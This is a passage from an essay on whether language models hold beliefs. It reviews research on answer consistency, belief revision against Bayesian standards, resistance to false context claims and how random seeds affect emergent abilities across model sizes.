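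Consistency rises most steeply between 4B and 8B when the models answer directly, but between 0.6B and 1.7B when they reason first. The 1.7B model with reasoning is slightly more consistent than the 8B model answering directly, which would be odd if stable answers depended on a new internal capacity in the 8B model. The sizes are also far apart, since each model has 1.75 to 2.8 times as many parameters as the one before. These results don't suggest a particular size at which consistency begins.

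"Right every time" is an all-or-nothing score, so the power formula predicts a late, steep rise if the wordings are independent, but they are far from independent. The 32B model's direct answers on TruthfulQA were right 61.3% of the time across the rewordings. With only five independent wordings per question, it would get every wording right for about 9% of questions, but it did so for 44.1%. Even the 0.6B model got every wording right for 8.5% of questions, when independence would predict less than 0.1%. A common state behind the answers to each question would produce this pattern, but so would some questions being easy in any wording.

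Faghih and colleagues interpret a correct answer to any one wording as a sign that the model knows the answer but can't always retrieve it. On that reading, the model resembles Schwitzgebel's man who usually can't recall his old neighbour's surname but sometimes can. This interpretation is safest for questions with thousands of possible answers. On TruthfulQA, a model can be right just by being cautious, and each extra wording gives it another chance to do so.

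### Consistency without accuracy

A person can hold a false belief firmly, so consistency and accuracy need separate scores. Qwen3-1.7B's direct answers were right on 16.9% of the original TruthfulQA questions, and its majority answers across the rewordings were also right on 16.9%, yet the label changed on 23.1% of the questions. Accuracy stayed the same because the gains and losses cancelled out.

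Labelling answers only as correct or incorrect also misses some inconsistency. If a model names a different wrong person for each wording, all its answers count as incorrect and it appears consistent. For GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues also compared the numbers the models gave. The 0.6B model gave different numbers for two randomly chosen wordings 42% of the time, but one answer was correct and the other incorrect only 23% of the time. For the 32B model, the figures were 11% and 9%. Small models are therefore even less consistent than the labels suggest, because their wrong answers vary with the wording, whereas a false belief would produce the same wrong answer each time.

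In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made consistency part of their definition of belief. They wanted to measure lying, and a model can't lie about something if it has no belief about it. So they asked each model about a proposition three times without pressure to lie, and added two indirect questions if the proposition was yes-or-no. If the answers conflicted or the model lacked the knowledge, they recorded the model as having no belief about it.

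Larger models passed these checks more often. Ren and colleagues also scored whether the beliefs were true. In the Qwen2.5 family, the model had a consistent and true belief on 20.8% of propositions at 0.5 billion parameters, 28.8% at 1.5 billion, 46.8% at 3 billion and 66.0% at 72 billion. These figures combine consistency with knowledge, so they can't show how fast consistency alone improves. But they support the results on rewording with evidence from different questions and a different family.

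### Scoring an implication against chance

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested logical relations by giving a model the start of a sentence and recording the probability of a particular next word, rather than by asking questions. Raw probabilities are hard to interpret because they must add up to 1, so each of several good continuations can have a low probability. The researchers therefore multiplied the odds of each word by an estimate of the number of plausible continuations. If a word has a raw probability of 1% and there are about fifty plausible continuations, the adjusted probability is about 34%. They treated the adjusted figure as the probability that the model accepts the completed statement.

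Take the sentence "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of …", which is about the cat flea. Anything that is a flea is an insect, so a model that accepts "flea" should also accept "insect". Let p₁ be the adjusted probability of "flea" and p₂ that of "insect". The implication fails only if the model accepts "flea" and rejects "insect", so the probability that it holds is

1 − p₁(1 − p₂).

If both probabilities were 0.5, this would equal 0.75, which serves as the chance level. The score is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the model achieves:

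score = (probability that the implication holds − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75).

A perfect score is 1, chance is 0, and a negative score is worse than chance. The smallest and largest Gemma 3 models tested compare as follows.

| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| "flea" (p₁) | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| "insect" (p₂) | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Probability that the implication holds | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Score | 0.94 | −2.2 |

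The small model does almost perfectly and the large one very badly. This pattern held across hundreds of examples. The next table gives the percentage of examples on which each Gemma 3 model beat chance.

| Constraint | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward implication: if it is a flea, it is an insect | 79.7 | 65.1 | 50.8 | 45.2 |
| Transitivity: if a retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, a retriever is a mammal | 81.0 | 69.0 | 46.9 | 40.4 |
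| Negation: accept exactly one of a statement and its denial | 18.5 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| Exclusive categories: accept exactly one of "mammal" and "reptile" | 48.7 | 57.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| Exclusive places: accept exactly one of "in France" and "in Germany" | 18.5 | 12.4 | 19.9 | 23.8 |

Forward implication and transitivity also declined in Qwen3 and Llama 3. The decline persisted in all three families when Richardson and colleagues adjusted the probabilities in other ways. The scores for exclusive places are less reliable, because a different adjustment raised the 12B model's result from 23.8% to 59.4%.

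On negation, no model in any family beat chance on even a quarter of the examples, and size made almost no difference. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) had models judge claims directly, and every model tested was less consistent between a claim and its denial than between two wordings of the same claim. But when shown relevant evidence, a Qwen model and a Llama model were exactly consistent on almost three quarters of the pairs. The method may therefore explain much of why the scores on next-word probabilities were so low.

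### Why the larger models score lower

As Gemma 3 models get larger, the average probability of the narrower statement ("flea") rises from 0.53 to 0.70, while that of the broader one ("insect") falls from 0.70 to 0.45. Both changes make the implication more likely to fail.

The first change is an improvement. The 270M model gives "flea" a probability of only 0.07, so it satisfies the implication mainly by failing to recognise the flea. A model that rejected every statement would satisfy every implication, just as the silent 0.6B model looked consistent on SimpleQA. The second change may have to do with writing rather than belief. Someone who knows the animal is a flea will probably complete the sentence with "flea", because "insect" is less informative. A low probability for "insect" as the next word doesn't mean the model would deny that fleas are insects if asked.

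Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse overall. They ran a stricter version of the test, in which a model had to accept all the true statements in each example. The decline then disappeared in Gemma 3, whose results on forward implication were 39.5%, 40.0%, 42.9% and 40.7% from the smallest model to the largest. Qwen3 showed no steady decline either. But Llama 3 still fell from 60.8% at 1 billion parameters to 43.9% at 8 billion, so empty successes by small models can't fully explain the decline.

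### Does size put the models in the right order?

Both studies included five of the same Qwen3 sizes, so we can compare the kinds of consistency directly. The first column of figures shows the percentage of GSM8K questions without conflicting labels, for direct answers. The other columns show the percentage of examples on which the model beat chance.

| Size | Rewording | Forward implication | Negation |
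|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 52.5 | 82.8 | 17.2 |
| 1.7B | 68.3 | 75.3 | 18.9 |
| 4B | 76.9 | 73.0 | 19.3 |
| 8B | 79.2 | 69.6 | 20.8 |
| 14B | 82.8 | 64.1 | 20.9 |

The five models rank in exactly opposite orders on rewording and forward implication. A sorites needs an order in which each step moves towards the clear case, so a series ordered by size has the same problem as one ordered by checkpoints, where accuracy sometimes fell as training went on. If going from 8B to 14B makes a model more consistent in one way and less consistent in another, we can't tell from size alone which of the two is closer to having beliefs. Ranking the models by loss would not help, because loss usually falls as the models in a family grow, which would leave the order the same.

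Combining the measures into a single score requires weighting each kind of consistency, and no account of belief supplies the weights. If one model instead ranks above another only when it does at least as well on every measure, no two of these five models can be ranked.

It is more reasonable to question whether forward implication, scored in this way, measures closeness to belief. The smallest models do well on it partly because they don't recognise the things the sentences are about, which hardly brings them closer to belief. Without that column, ordering the models by size gives the same order as their rewording scores and is at least compatible with their negation scores. The MASK results also favour this answer, because Ren and colleagues asked the models questions in words and found the larger models more consistent.

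A direct test would be to ask every size of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 whether the cat flea is a flea and, separately, whether it is an insect, then measure how often models that answer yes to the first question answer no to the second. If that rate falls as size grows, the conflict comes from reading beliefs off next-word probabilities. If it rises, larger models become less consistent in this respect, and size is the wrong order for the series. Even a falling rate would cover only some kinds of consistency, since a model could get all the implications right and still make choices that don't fit the probabilities it gives.

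## Revising and resisting: how models of different sizes treat new claims

A man who insists that the chemist closes at six while standing in front of a sign giving the closing time as eight is consistent, but he is ignoring the evidence. He fails at belief revision, which also requires keeping a view when the new claim is weak. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, give the example of someone who hears that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety flies. After learning that Tweety is a penguin, this person should drop that conclusion but still believe that Tweety is a bird and that birds usually fly.

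### Bayes' rule as the standard

Bayes' rule sets how far a view should move. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds on a claim by a ratio that measures the strength of the evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that the chemist closes at six and a 20% chance that it closes at eight, so your odds on six are 4 to 1. At half past six you see the lights on. You would expect this on 90% of days if the shop closes at eight, but on only 18% if it closes at six, because staff sometimes stay to tidy up. Multiplying your odds by the ratio of these, 0.18 ÷ 0.90 or one fifth, lowers them to 4 to 5, so your confidence in six falls to 44%. If instead a stranger who knows nothing about the shop tells you it closes at eight, the ratio is 1, because the stranger would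 have said so either way, and you should stay at 80%. Multiplying the odds by this ratio leads you to revise your belief in the first case and keep it in the second.

Two people who agree on how probable the evidence is under each alternative should multiply their odds by the same ratio, however confident each was beforehand.

### Do these norms apply to language models?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because no norm of rationality applies to it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is also arational, even if its internal states represent the world.

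Their argument rests on what makes a state a belief. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, your belief is defective, though there would be nothing wrong with just imagining it. When a model is trained on text, the standard for its internal states is whether they help predict the text, so a false but simple picture of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text well. On this view, such states are not beliefs, and there is no reason to demand that they be coherent, since the training text contradicts itself.

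Further training can change this. When people reward a model for truthful answers, its states can acquire truth as their aim, and norms of coherence then apply. Hofweber and colleagues extend this to degrees of belief with an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model is 70% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. Changing these to 55% and 45% lowers the total squared error by 0.045 whether or not it rains. A model that aims at truth therefore has a reason to make its confidences add up to 100%.

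Hofweber and colleagues do not extend the argument to Bayes' rule. People get evidence by observing the world or learning from others, but the researchers find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. Retraining or editing a model may change its beliefs, but the change comes from outside and is not a rational response by the model.

The most serious objection is that the argument seems to rule out human beliefs too. Herrmann and Levinstein's reply to Shanahan also applies here. If human beliefs can aim at truth although evolution selected for reproduction, a text predictor's states could too. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that people also correct their beliefs against the world throughout their lives. That reply is reasonable, but it relies mostly on contact with the world, as Shanahan's argument does. Their doubt about evidence is less convincing, because they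 count learning from others as a source of evidence for people, and users tell chatbots things all the time.

If Hofweber and colleagues are right, the models in the Pythia family have no beliefs, so they cannot revise them well or badly. Experimenters can still measure how closely a model's output follows the Bayesian standard within a single prompt, while its parameters stay fixed. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that approximating Bayesian prediction in such tests does not prove that training itself follows Bayes' rule. The training steps between neighbouring checkpoints are therefore not revisions of belief in this sense.

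### False claims and stray words

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how strongly a sentence pulls a model towards a word it contains. They used seven models from the Cerebras-GPT family, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion. Each model had to complete a factual sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Before it came one of four kinds of context:

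- *counterfactual*: "The capital of Germany is Munich."
- *related*: "The capital of France is Paris."
- *irrelevant*: "Dolphins are mammals."
- *random*: a single stray word, such as "Telescope."

They recorded how much the context raised the logit of the distracting word ("Munich", "Paris", "mammals" or "Telescope"). A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. In both families, the boost E roughly followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

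E(N) = a × N^b.

| Context | b, Cerebras-GPT | b, Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Related | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Irrelevant | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Random | +0.22 | +0.16 |

A negative b means that larger models resist the word better. In Cerebras-GPT, each doubling in size cuts the boost from a false claim by about 20% and raises the boost from a stray word by about 16%. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that two tendencies grow with size, one to repeat whatever appeared in the context and one to filter out what conflicts with stored knowledge. A stray word doesn't conflict with stored knowledge, so it isn't filtered out. The researchers did not look inside the models for either mechanism.

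The next table gives the boosts for each size of Cerebras-GPT. The last column shows the true answer's logit minus the false answer's after the model has read the false claim.

| Size | Boost from a false claim | Boost from a stray word | True minus false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 9.69 | 0.82 | −5.53 |
| 256M | 7.99 | 0.89 | −3.38 |
| 590M | 6.50 | 0.87 | −2.35 |
| 1.3B | 4.54 | 1.28 | −0.27 |
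| 2.7B | 2.46 | 1.76 | −0.95 |
| 6.7B | 2.77 | 1.93 | −0.11 |
| 13B | 2.30 | 1.97 | +1.03 |

By this measure, the largest model resists false claims about four times as well as the smallest but copies stray words about twice as readily. Even so, the largest model is less likely to answer "Telescope" after seeing it as a stray word, because the true answer leads the stray word by 8.24 in that model and by 5.54 in the smallest. The two trends are therefore less of a problem for a series ordered by size than the conflicting measures of consistency were.

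"Four times" also depends on the scale. A difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between two answers, so we can convert the results into odds. The false claim cuts the odds of the true answer over the false one by a factor of about 665 in the smallest model and about 3 in the largest. If we read these odds as degrees of belief, the largest model treats the same sentence as much weaker evidence. Greater initial confidence in Berlin can't alone explain the difference, because under Bayes' rule the factor doesn't depend on prior confidence.

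### No size at which resistance begins

Doubling the parameter count N multiplies the boost E by 2^b, whether N is 100 million or 10 billion, so the formula gives no particular size at which resistance begins. Nor is resistance complete at any size under the formula, because the boost never reaches zero. Halving the boost takes about eight times as many parameters in Cerebras-GPT and about fifteen times as many in Pythia.

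As with multiple-choice grading, a smooth trend can produce a sudden change in which answer ranks first. In the last column of the table, only the 13B model ranks the true answer first, so someone who recorded only the top answer would say that resistance begins between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. In Pythia, the true answer already ranks first at 410 million, so the size at which the top answer changes differs between the families.

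Pythia is better evidence for a smooth law than Cerebras-GPT. Its boost from false claims falls from 4.85 to 2.06 across six model sizes, and the fitted curve matches these values almost exactly (R² = 0.998). The fit for Cerebras-GPT is weaker (R² = 0.93) because the boost nearly halves between 1.3B and 2.7B and then rises slightly. With so few sizes, a fitted curve can't rule out a small jump between two of them.

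### Nineteen ways to make a false claim

People rarely state a falsehood as baldly as "The capital of Germany is Munich." In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) expressed each of 3,462 false claims in nineteen ways, including a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), an appeal to authority, hearsay and sarcasm. They tested each model only on facts it had answered correctly without the false claim. After presenting the claim, they asked one yes-or-no question about the true answer and another about the false answer. A model counted as following the context only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. The context-following rate is the number of these cases divided by the number in which the model clearly sided with either the context or its earlier knowledge.

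In Llama 3 (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (1, 12 and 27 billion), larger models tended to accept false claims less often. The 1B Gemma model trained to follow instructions accepted almost all of them. Du, Wastl and colleagues suggest that resistance may be an emergent capability in these families, but three sizes per family are too few to show that it appears suddenly, especially in Gemma 3, where the second-smallest model is twelve times the size of the smallest. The Pythia models, which are more closely spaced in size, show how a gradual trend could give the same result.

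The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, followed the context at a high and fairly stable rate. Du, Wastl and colleagues do not establish why. Instruction training may have hidden an effect of size. It usually made models less likely to follow a false claim, but Qwen3-8B followed the context 18.1% more than its base version. The design of the largest model could also matter. It uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token, so it's not obvious that it should count as larger than the 8B model. Comparing base models of several sizes that use all their parameters for every token would test both explanations.

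The wording results bear more directly on revision. Across the models, appeals to authority were more persuasive than average, while weak claims ("might be") and reports of someone's belief were less persuasive. A careful listener would make the same distinctions. But claims phrased as if for a child were also more persuasive, even though that phrasing is no evidence that a claim is true. Suppositions were persuasive too, though a model that answers "London" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be answering within the supposition. In Gemma 3, the differences between kinds of wording grew with model size, which could mean that larger models weigh sources more carefully or that they are more sensitive to style.

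### Resisting without revising

All the claims in that experiment were false, as were the counterfactual contexts in Kukreja and colleagues' tests. A model that never changed its answer would resist every one of them perfectly and revise nothing. Wilie and colleagues designed their test, Belief-R, to separate the two. It first gives a model two premises:

- If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
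- She has an essay to finish.

From the first two premises, the model should conclude that a student will study late in the library. It is then given a third. When the third premise is "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", most people become unsure of the conclusion, because the library might be closed. When it is "If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library", they keep the conclusion. The test scores models separately on updating and keeping conclusions, then averages the two scores.

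Wilie and colleagues tested about thirty models available in 2024. Most of the smaller, openly available models almost never updated their conclusions. The larger ones did better, but none scored much above 50% on the combined measure, and models that were good at updating their conclusions tended to be bad at keeping them. A model that always keeps its first conclusion would also score 50%, with 0% on updating and 100% on keeping.

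The test may be unfair to some of the models that never updated. The question is what "necessarily" follows if the premises are true. In standard logic, the first two premises still guarantee that she will study late, whatever a third premise adds. A model that follows standard logic therefore scores zero for updating, and that score is a poor guide to how it would respond to real evidence.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) avoids much of this problem by also replacing or removing premises, so that an earlier conclusion can lose its support. Qwen3-0.6B answered "Uncertain" every time after the premises changed. The 1.7B and 4B models each kept an outdated answer in 60% of the cases where their first answer was right but should have changed. The 1.7B model always updated correctly when a new premise supported the conclusion, but never when a premise was removed or a new fact defeated the conclusion.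 Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model of about the same size as Qwen3-4B, kept an outdated answer in only 20% of cases, so size was not the only influence. Dhanda used 20 or 30 problems per model, too few to establish a trend.

### Updating by the right amount

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison across sizes in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* They gave models prompts such as "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is" and recorded the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare". They also measured these probabilities without the first sentence, and the probability of the first sentence given each author. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate how far the first sentence should shift the odds between Austen and Shakespeare. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual shifts.

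This correlation rose with size in all five families tested, except between the two largest GPT-2 models. In Pythia it rose from 0.505 at 0.21 billion parameters to 0.681 at 12 billion, or about 0.03 per doubling. Every model still updated less than Bayes' rule predicted. Pythia-12B's log odds moved by only about 0.4 for each unit predicted. Four Pythia models followed through training showed no significant trend, so their checkpoints, the finest series available, do not yet show when this kind of updating develops. Imran and colleagues also did not test an untrained network as a baseline.

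They chose correlation because, under average squared error, a model that has learned nothing would count as a perfect Bayesian. If a model gives every token the same probability, its predicted and actual movement are both zero, so its error is zero.

Their score also depends on the model's own estimate of how probable the evidence is, so a model could do well with badly mistaken estimates. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, used coin flips, for which the right answer is known. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next flip should be

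(1 + number of heads) ÷ (2 + number of flips).

If every possible bias of a coin is considered equally likely at the start, then after eight heads in ten flips the Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. In tests of seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often overshot towards 0% or 100%. Larger models were better at telling differently biased coins apart, but their estimates did not get steadily closer to the Bayesian answer as model size increased.

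Newer models still make numerical errors when they update. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports inaccurate updating across model families and release years when models must state a probability without first reasoning in writing, even though they could set out Bayes' rule correctly. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that how closely a model follows Bayes' rule depends on how it takes in the evidence. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and the rule of thumb often did better on practical tasks. They conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately. Applying Bayes' rule exactly to inaccurate probabilities can still give a bad answer, so a departure from the rule is not always a failure to learn from evidence.

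Researchers could test revising and resisting together on Pythia models of different sizes and at different checkpoints. They could give each model well-supported corrections and baseless claims, record how much each claim shifted the model's answer, and use AUC to measure how well the size of the shift distinguishes the corrections from the baseless claims. A model whose answers never shifted would score 0.5, as would one whose answers shifted equally for every claim.

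## Models of the same size that differ only in their random seed

Researchers who plot an ability against model size usually have only one model at each size, as with GPT-3. They have to assume that a second model of the same size, trained from another seed, would have done about as well. This assumption is wrong for some abilities, even though the seed fixes only a run's random choices.

### Two hundred seeds at each size

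In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. A network should manage the longer sums if it has learned a general method of adding, but fail if it relies on shortcuts suited to shorter ones. To make the task learnable, the researchers had the networks write each answer backwards, units first, and added markers to the prompts to show which digits belonged together.

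A transformer is a stack of layers, each with one or more attention heads. For each token, a head's attention pattern is the proportion of information it brings in from each earlier token. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of heads per layer from 1 to 12 in networks with six layers, and the number of layers from 1 to 12 in networks with eight heads per layer. They trained 200 networks of each design, all from different seeds.

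At the smallest sizes every network failed on the longer sums. At many of the larger sizes the scores were bimodal, with a cluster of failures, a cluster of successes and little in between. As the networks grew, the share of successes and the average score of the successful networks both rose gradually. The most common score, however, jumped from low to high when successes came to outnumber failures. Some networks still failed at the largest sizes.

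An invented case shows how a smooth average can go with all-or-nothing models. Suppose that 3 of 10 seeds succeed at one size and 7 of 10 at the next, and that a success scores 100% and a failure 0%. The average rises from 30% to 70%, although no model scores 30% or 70%, and the most common score goes from 0% to 100%. A researcher who trains just one model of each size would see one of four things:

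| Smaller model | Larger model | Chance | Likely report |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | succeeds | 49% | the ability appears suddenly |
| fails | fails | 21% | neither size has the ability |
| succeeds | succeeds | 21% | both sizes have the ability |
| succeeds | fails | 9% | the ability disappears with size |

Zhao and colleagues found this variety in their own results. When they joined the results for networks of different sizes that shared a seed number, some of the curves jumped and others rose steadily. The starting weights that a seed produces in a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces in a large one, so each point on a curve is in effect a new random draw.

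Researchers who study animal learning have met the same problem. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, argue that averaging over a group of animals makes learning look gradual even when each animal improves in steps, because the steps come at different times. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Estes warned early on that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same average curve.

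Measuring a success rate also takes many seeds. If 3 of 10 runs succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. With 200 runs, the margin is about seven percentage points either way, which is why the gradual rise in the addition experiment is credible.

### Why a continuous score keeps the clusters

Scoring by exact match could have produced the two clusters, just as it can steepen the curves at issue in the dispute over emergent abilities. Small differences in per-digit accuracy could put networks at opposite ends of the scale. By the power formula, a network that gets each of 40 digits right with probability 0.95 gets 13% of the sums right. At 0.99 it gets 67% right, and at 0.999 it gets 96%.

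Zhao and colleagues checked this with a score that has no cut-off. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any token of the answer, then averaged these losses over all the test sums. They used the worst token because errors are rare and an average over the whole answer would hide them. A tiny change in a network's probabilities changes this score only slightly. If exact match had split one continuous group of networks in two, they should have formed a single group under this score, but they still formed two clusters.

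The clusters also remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the loss with the lowest probability that the network gave to any correct token. This check matters because even a continuous scale can make one group look like two by stretching some differences and squeezing others. In a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, the failures were more spread out under the loss measure but still formed a separate peak.

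Some abilities come in degrees at small sizes. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules, moving the main verb's auxiliary or moving whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule, which is correct, produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the second produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". Most networks with three layers scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different results, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100%, and some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. In this case larger networks were more clearly divided than smaller ones.

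### The smallest network that can succeed

The two clusters in the addition task appeared abruptly when the networks reached three layers, or two heads per layer, rather than separating slowly from a single group. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. No seed succeeds below it, and a few succeed just above it, but most runs succeed only at much larger sizes. A researcher with one network per size would probably overestimate the size at which the ability first appears.

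The minimum number of layers is uncertain. An appendix to the same study lists two-layer networks among the most clearly bimodal, which would lower the minimum from three layers to two.

Minimum capacity also can't be stated as a number of parameters. Some seeds of a network with six layers and two heads per layer learned to add, and by a standard estimate that network has about 1.2 million parameters outside its embeddings. No seed of a network with one layer and eight heads learned to add, although that network has about 3.1 million. In the counting task, single-layer networks of every width tested were almost perfect at the trained length but failed on sequences twice as long. Whether such a minimum could give belief a boundary is a separate question.

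Above the minimum, more parameters do not always help. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting networks, average accuracy fell over part of the range before rising again. Fewer seeds succeeded, but the networks that did succeed kept improving throughout, so average accuracy can fall even while every successful network performs better.

### Eighty copies of Qwen2.5

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took trained Qwen2.5 models and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained each whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. They made 80 such copies of each model.

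When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two clusters, one scoring close to 0% on MMLU and the other 25% or more. All the copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. The split at 0.5 billion also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test for more than one peak showed that it was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The distribution of loss on the training text, by contrast, had a single smooth peak, so two copies could be about equally good at predicting text and still fall into different clusters.

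The comparison between the two sizes is not quite fair, since the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice. Whether copies of either size split also depends on the data. When more than 20% of the data was exam questions, all the copies of the smaller model reached about 25% or better, and with fewer exam questions, copies of the larger model split too.

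Guessing would score 25%, so a copy that scores close to zero has failed to answer in the required form and may still know some of the answers. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe a similar gap in mice that were learning to lick for water after one tone and not after another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on occasional trials without a reward than on ordinary trials, so their usual performance understated what they had learned. The two clusters of Qwen copies are better evidence that the copies differ in their ability to answer in the required form than that they differ in knowledge.

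### Repeating a pattern in fifty Pythia runs

Baherwani and colleagues looked for a similar division in models trained from scratch on ordinary text. They used the fifty PolyPythias runs, ten at each size. Each model received a sequence followed by the same sequence without its last token, and had to predict that token. A run counted as successful if, at the end of training, the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

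All ten runs at 160 million parameters succeeded, as did all ten at 410 million. At smaller sizes, some runs succeeded and others never did. Among the successful runs, larger models acquired the ability earlier on average, but runs of the same size acquired it at very different times. Each successful run made the jump between neighbouring checkpoints already described, but averaging the ten runs would make the change look much more gradual.

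To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint before the jump with the first one after it. They ran the later model on the sequence and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then ran the earlier model on the same sequence, forcing each head in turn to use its later pattern while leaving all the weights unchanged. They chose the sixteen heads whose later patterns most raised the probability of the correct token and transplanted those patterns together.

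The transplant recovered most of the later model's performance, so the earlier checkpoint lacked little besides the right attention patterns. One of the important heads had learned to attend to the preceding token, and another to the matching place in the first copy of the sequence. Transplanting fewer patterns gave a smaller rise, so one can build hybrids that lie between the two checkpoints. The sixteen heads were the best performers on the test sequence itself, which may make the effect look somewhat larger than it would on a new sequence.

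Baherwani and colleagues also suggest why size raises the chance of success. In artificial tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern, networks with more heads learned better, perhaps because each head has a separate chance of finding the pattern. If each head independently had a 5% chance, a network with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time, one with 16 heads 56% and one with 32 heads 81%. Real heads are not independent, and copying needs at least two of them to work together, but this calculation shows how the chance of success can rise smoothly with the number of heads even though each search either succeeds or fails.

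The results above are for a single sequence, so saying that a model "has" the ability is still a simplification. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several sequences, the same model learned to complete them at different times, and only seven of the ten runs at 410 million parameters completed all of them. One of those seven is a run that van der Wal and colleagues had singled out for its spikes in loss and poor test scores, while two of the other three had ordinary training histories.

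### Induction heads arrive on schedule

The best-known earlier example of an abrupt change during training depends much less on the seed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern found earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes the word that followed it, "Dursley", more probable. This requires two heads in different layers, because a head in the earlier layer must first add information to each token about the token before it.

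In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models became much better at using distant context to predict the next token. One-layer models never made this change, which is an earlier example of a minimum capacity. But when Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a head could compare a token with its predecessor directly, a single layer was enough, so what mattered here was the arrangement of the parts rather than the number of parameters.

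Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that they could predict the start of the change before training began. If B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in a sequence, the number of training steps is roughly

e^13.26 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

The formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size as a variable did not significantly improve the fit. Three seeds for each of six training set-ups gave very similar timings. For a model trained like Pythia, the formula gives about 390 steps.

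Other research on Pythia gives mixed results on whether larger models learn earlier in training. Tigges, Hanna and Yu (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that several abilities appeared after similar amounts of training in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), which compares seeds at four Pythia sizes, reports that attention heads that attend to the preceding token form earlier in larger models.

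The results may differ because the skills differ in difficulty. Baherwani and colleagues found that even small models learn to complete a repeated word early, as the work on induction heads would suggest, but some never learn to copy a longer sequence. Seeds probably matter most when a skill is close to the limit of what models of that size can learn. Similarly, in the addition task, all the networks performed alike at the smallest sizes, and the clusters appeared only at sizes where success was possible.

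### The same size and different answers

Parameter count alone therefore does not settle whether a model has an ability of this kind. It can change the chance that a training run will produce the ability, but one run may produce it while another with the same count does not. In a sorites series ordered by size, with one model per size, the place where an ability first appears depends partly on which seeds the builder happened to use, and a model that has the ability may come before a larger one that lacks it.

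Adding long numbers and repeating a sequence are simple skills, not beliefs. A model can copy a string of digits without representing anything in the world or responding to evidence. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models and more sophisticated abilities follow the same pattern. The experiments on truth signals don't settle that question either, because Ravfogel and colleagues followed only one run of Pythia-6.9B.

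Van der Wal and colleagues found that PolyPythias models of the same size usually had similar average scores on multiple-choice tests, including science questions. They also compared the models' individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. After about training step 10,000, kappa between seeds stayed at around 0.5, so two models could get about the same number of questions right while often choosing different answers. This disagreement is a matter of degree and does not show that the models fall into two clusters.

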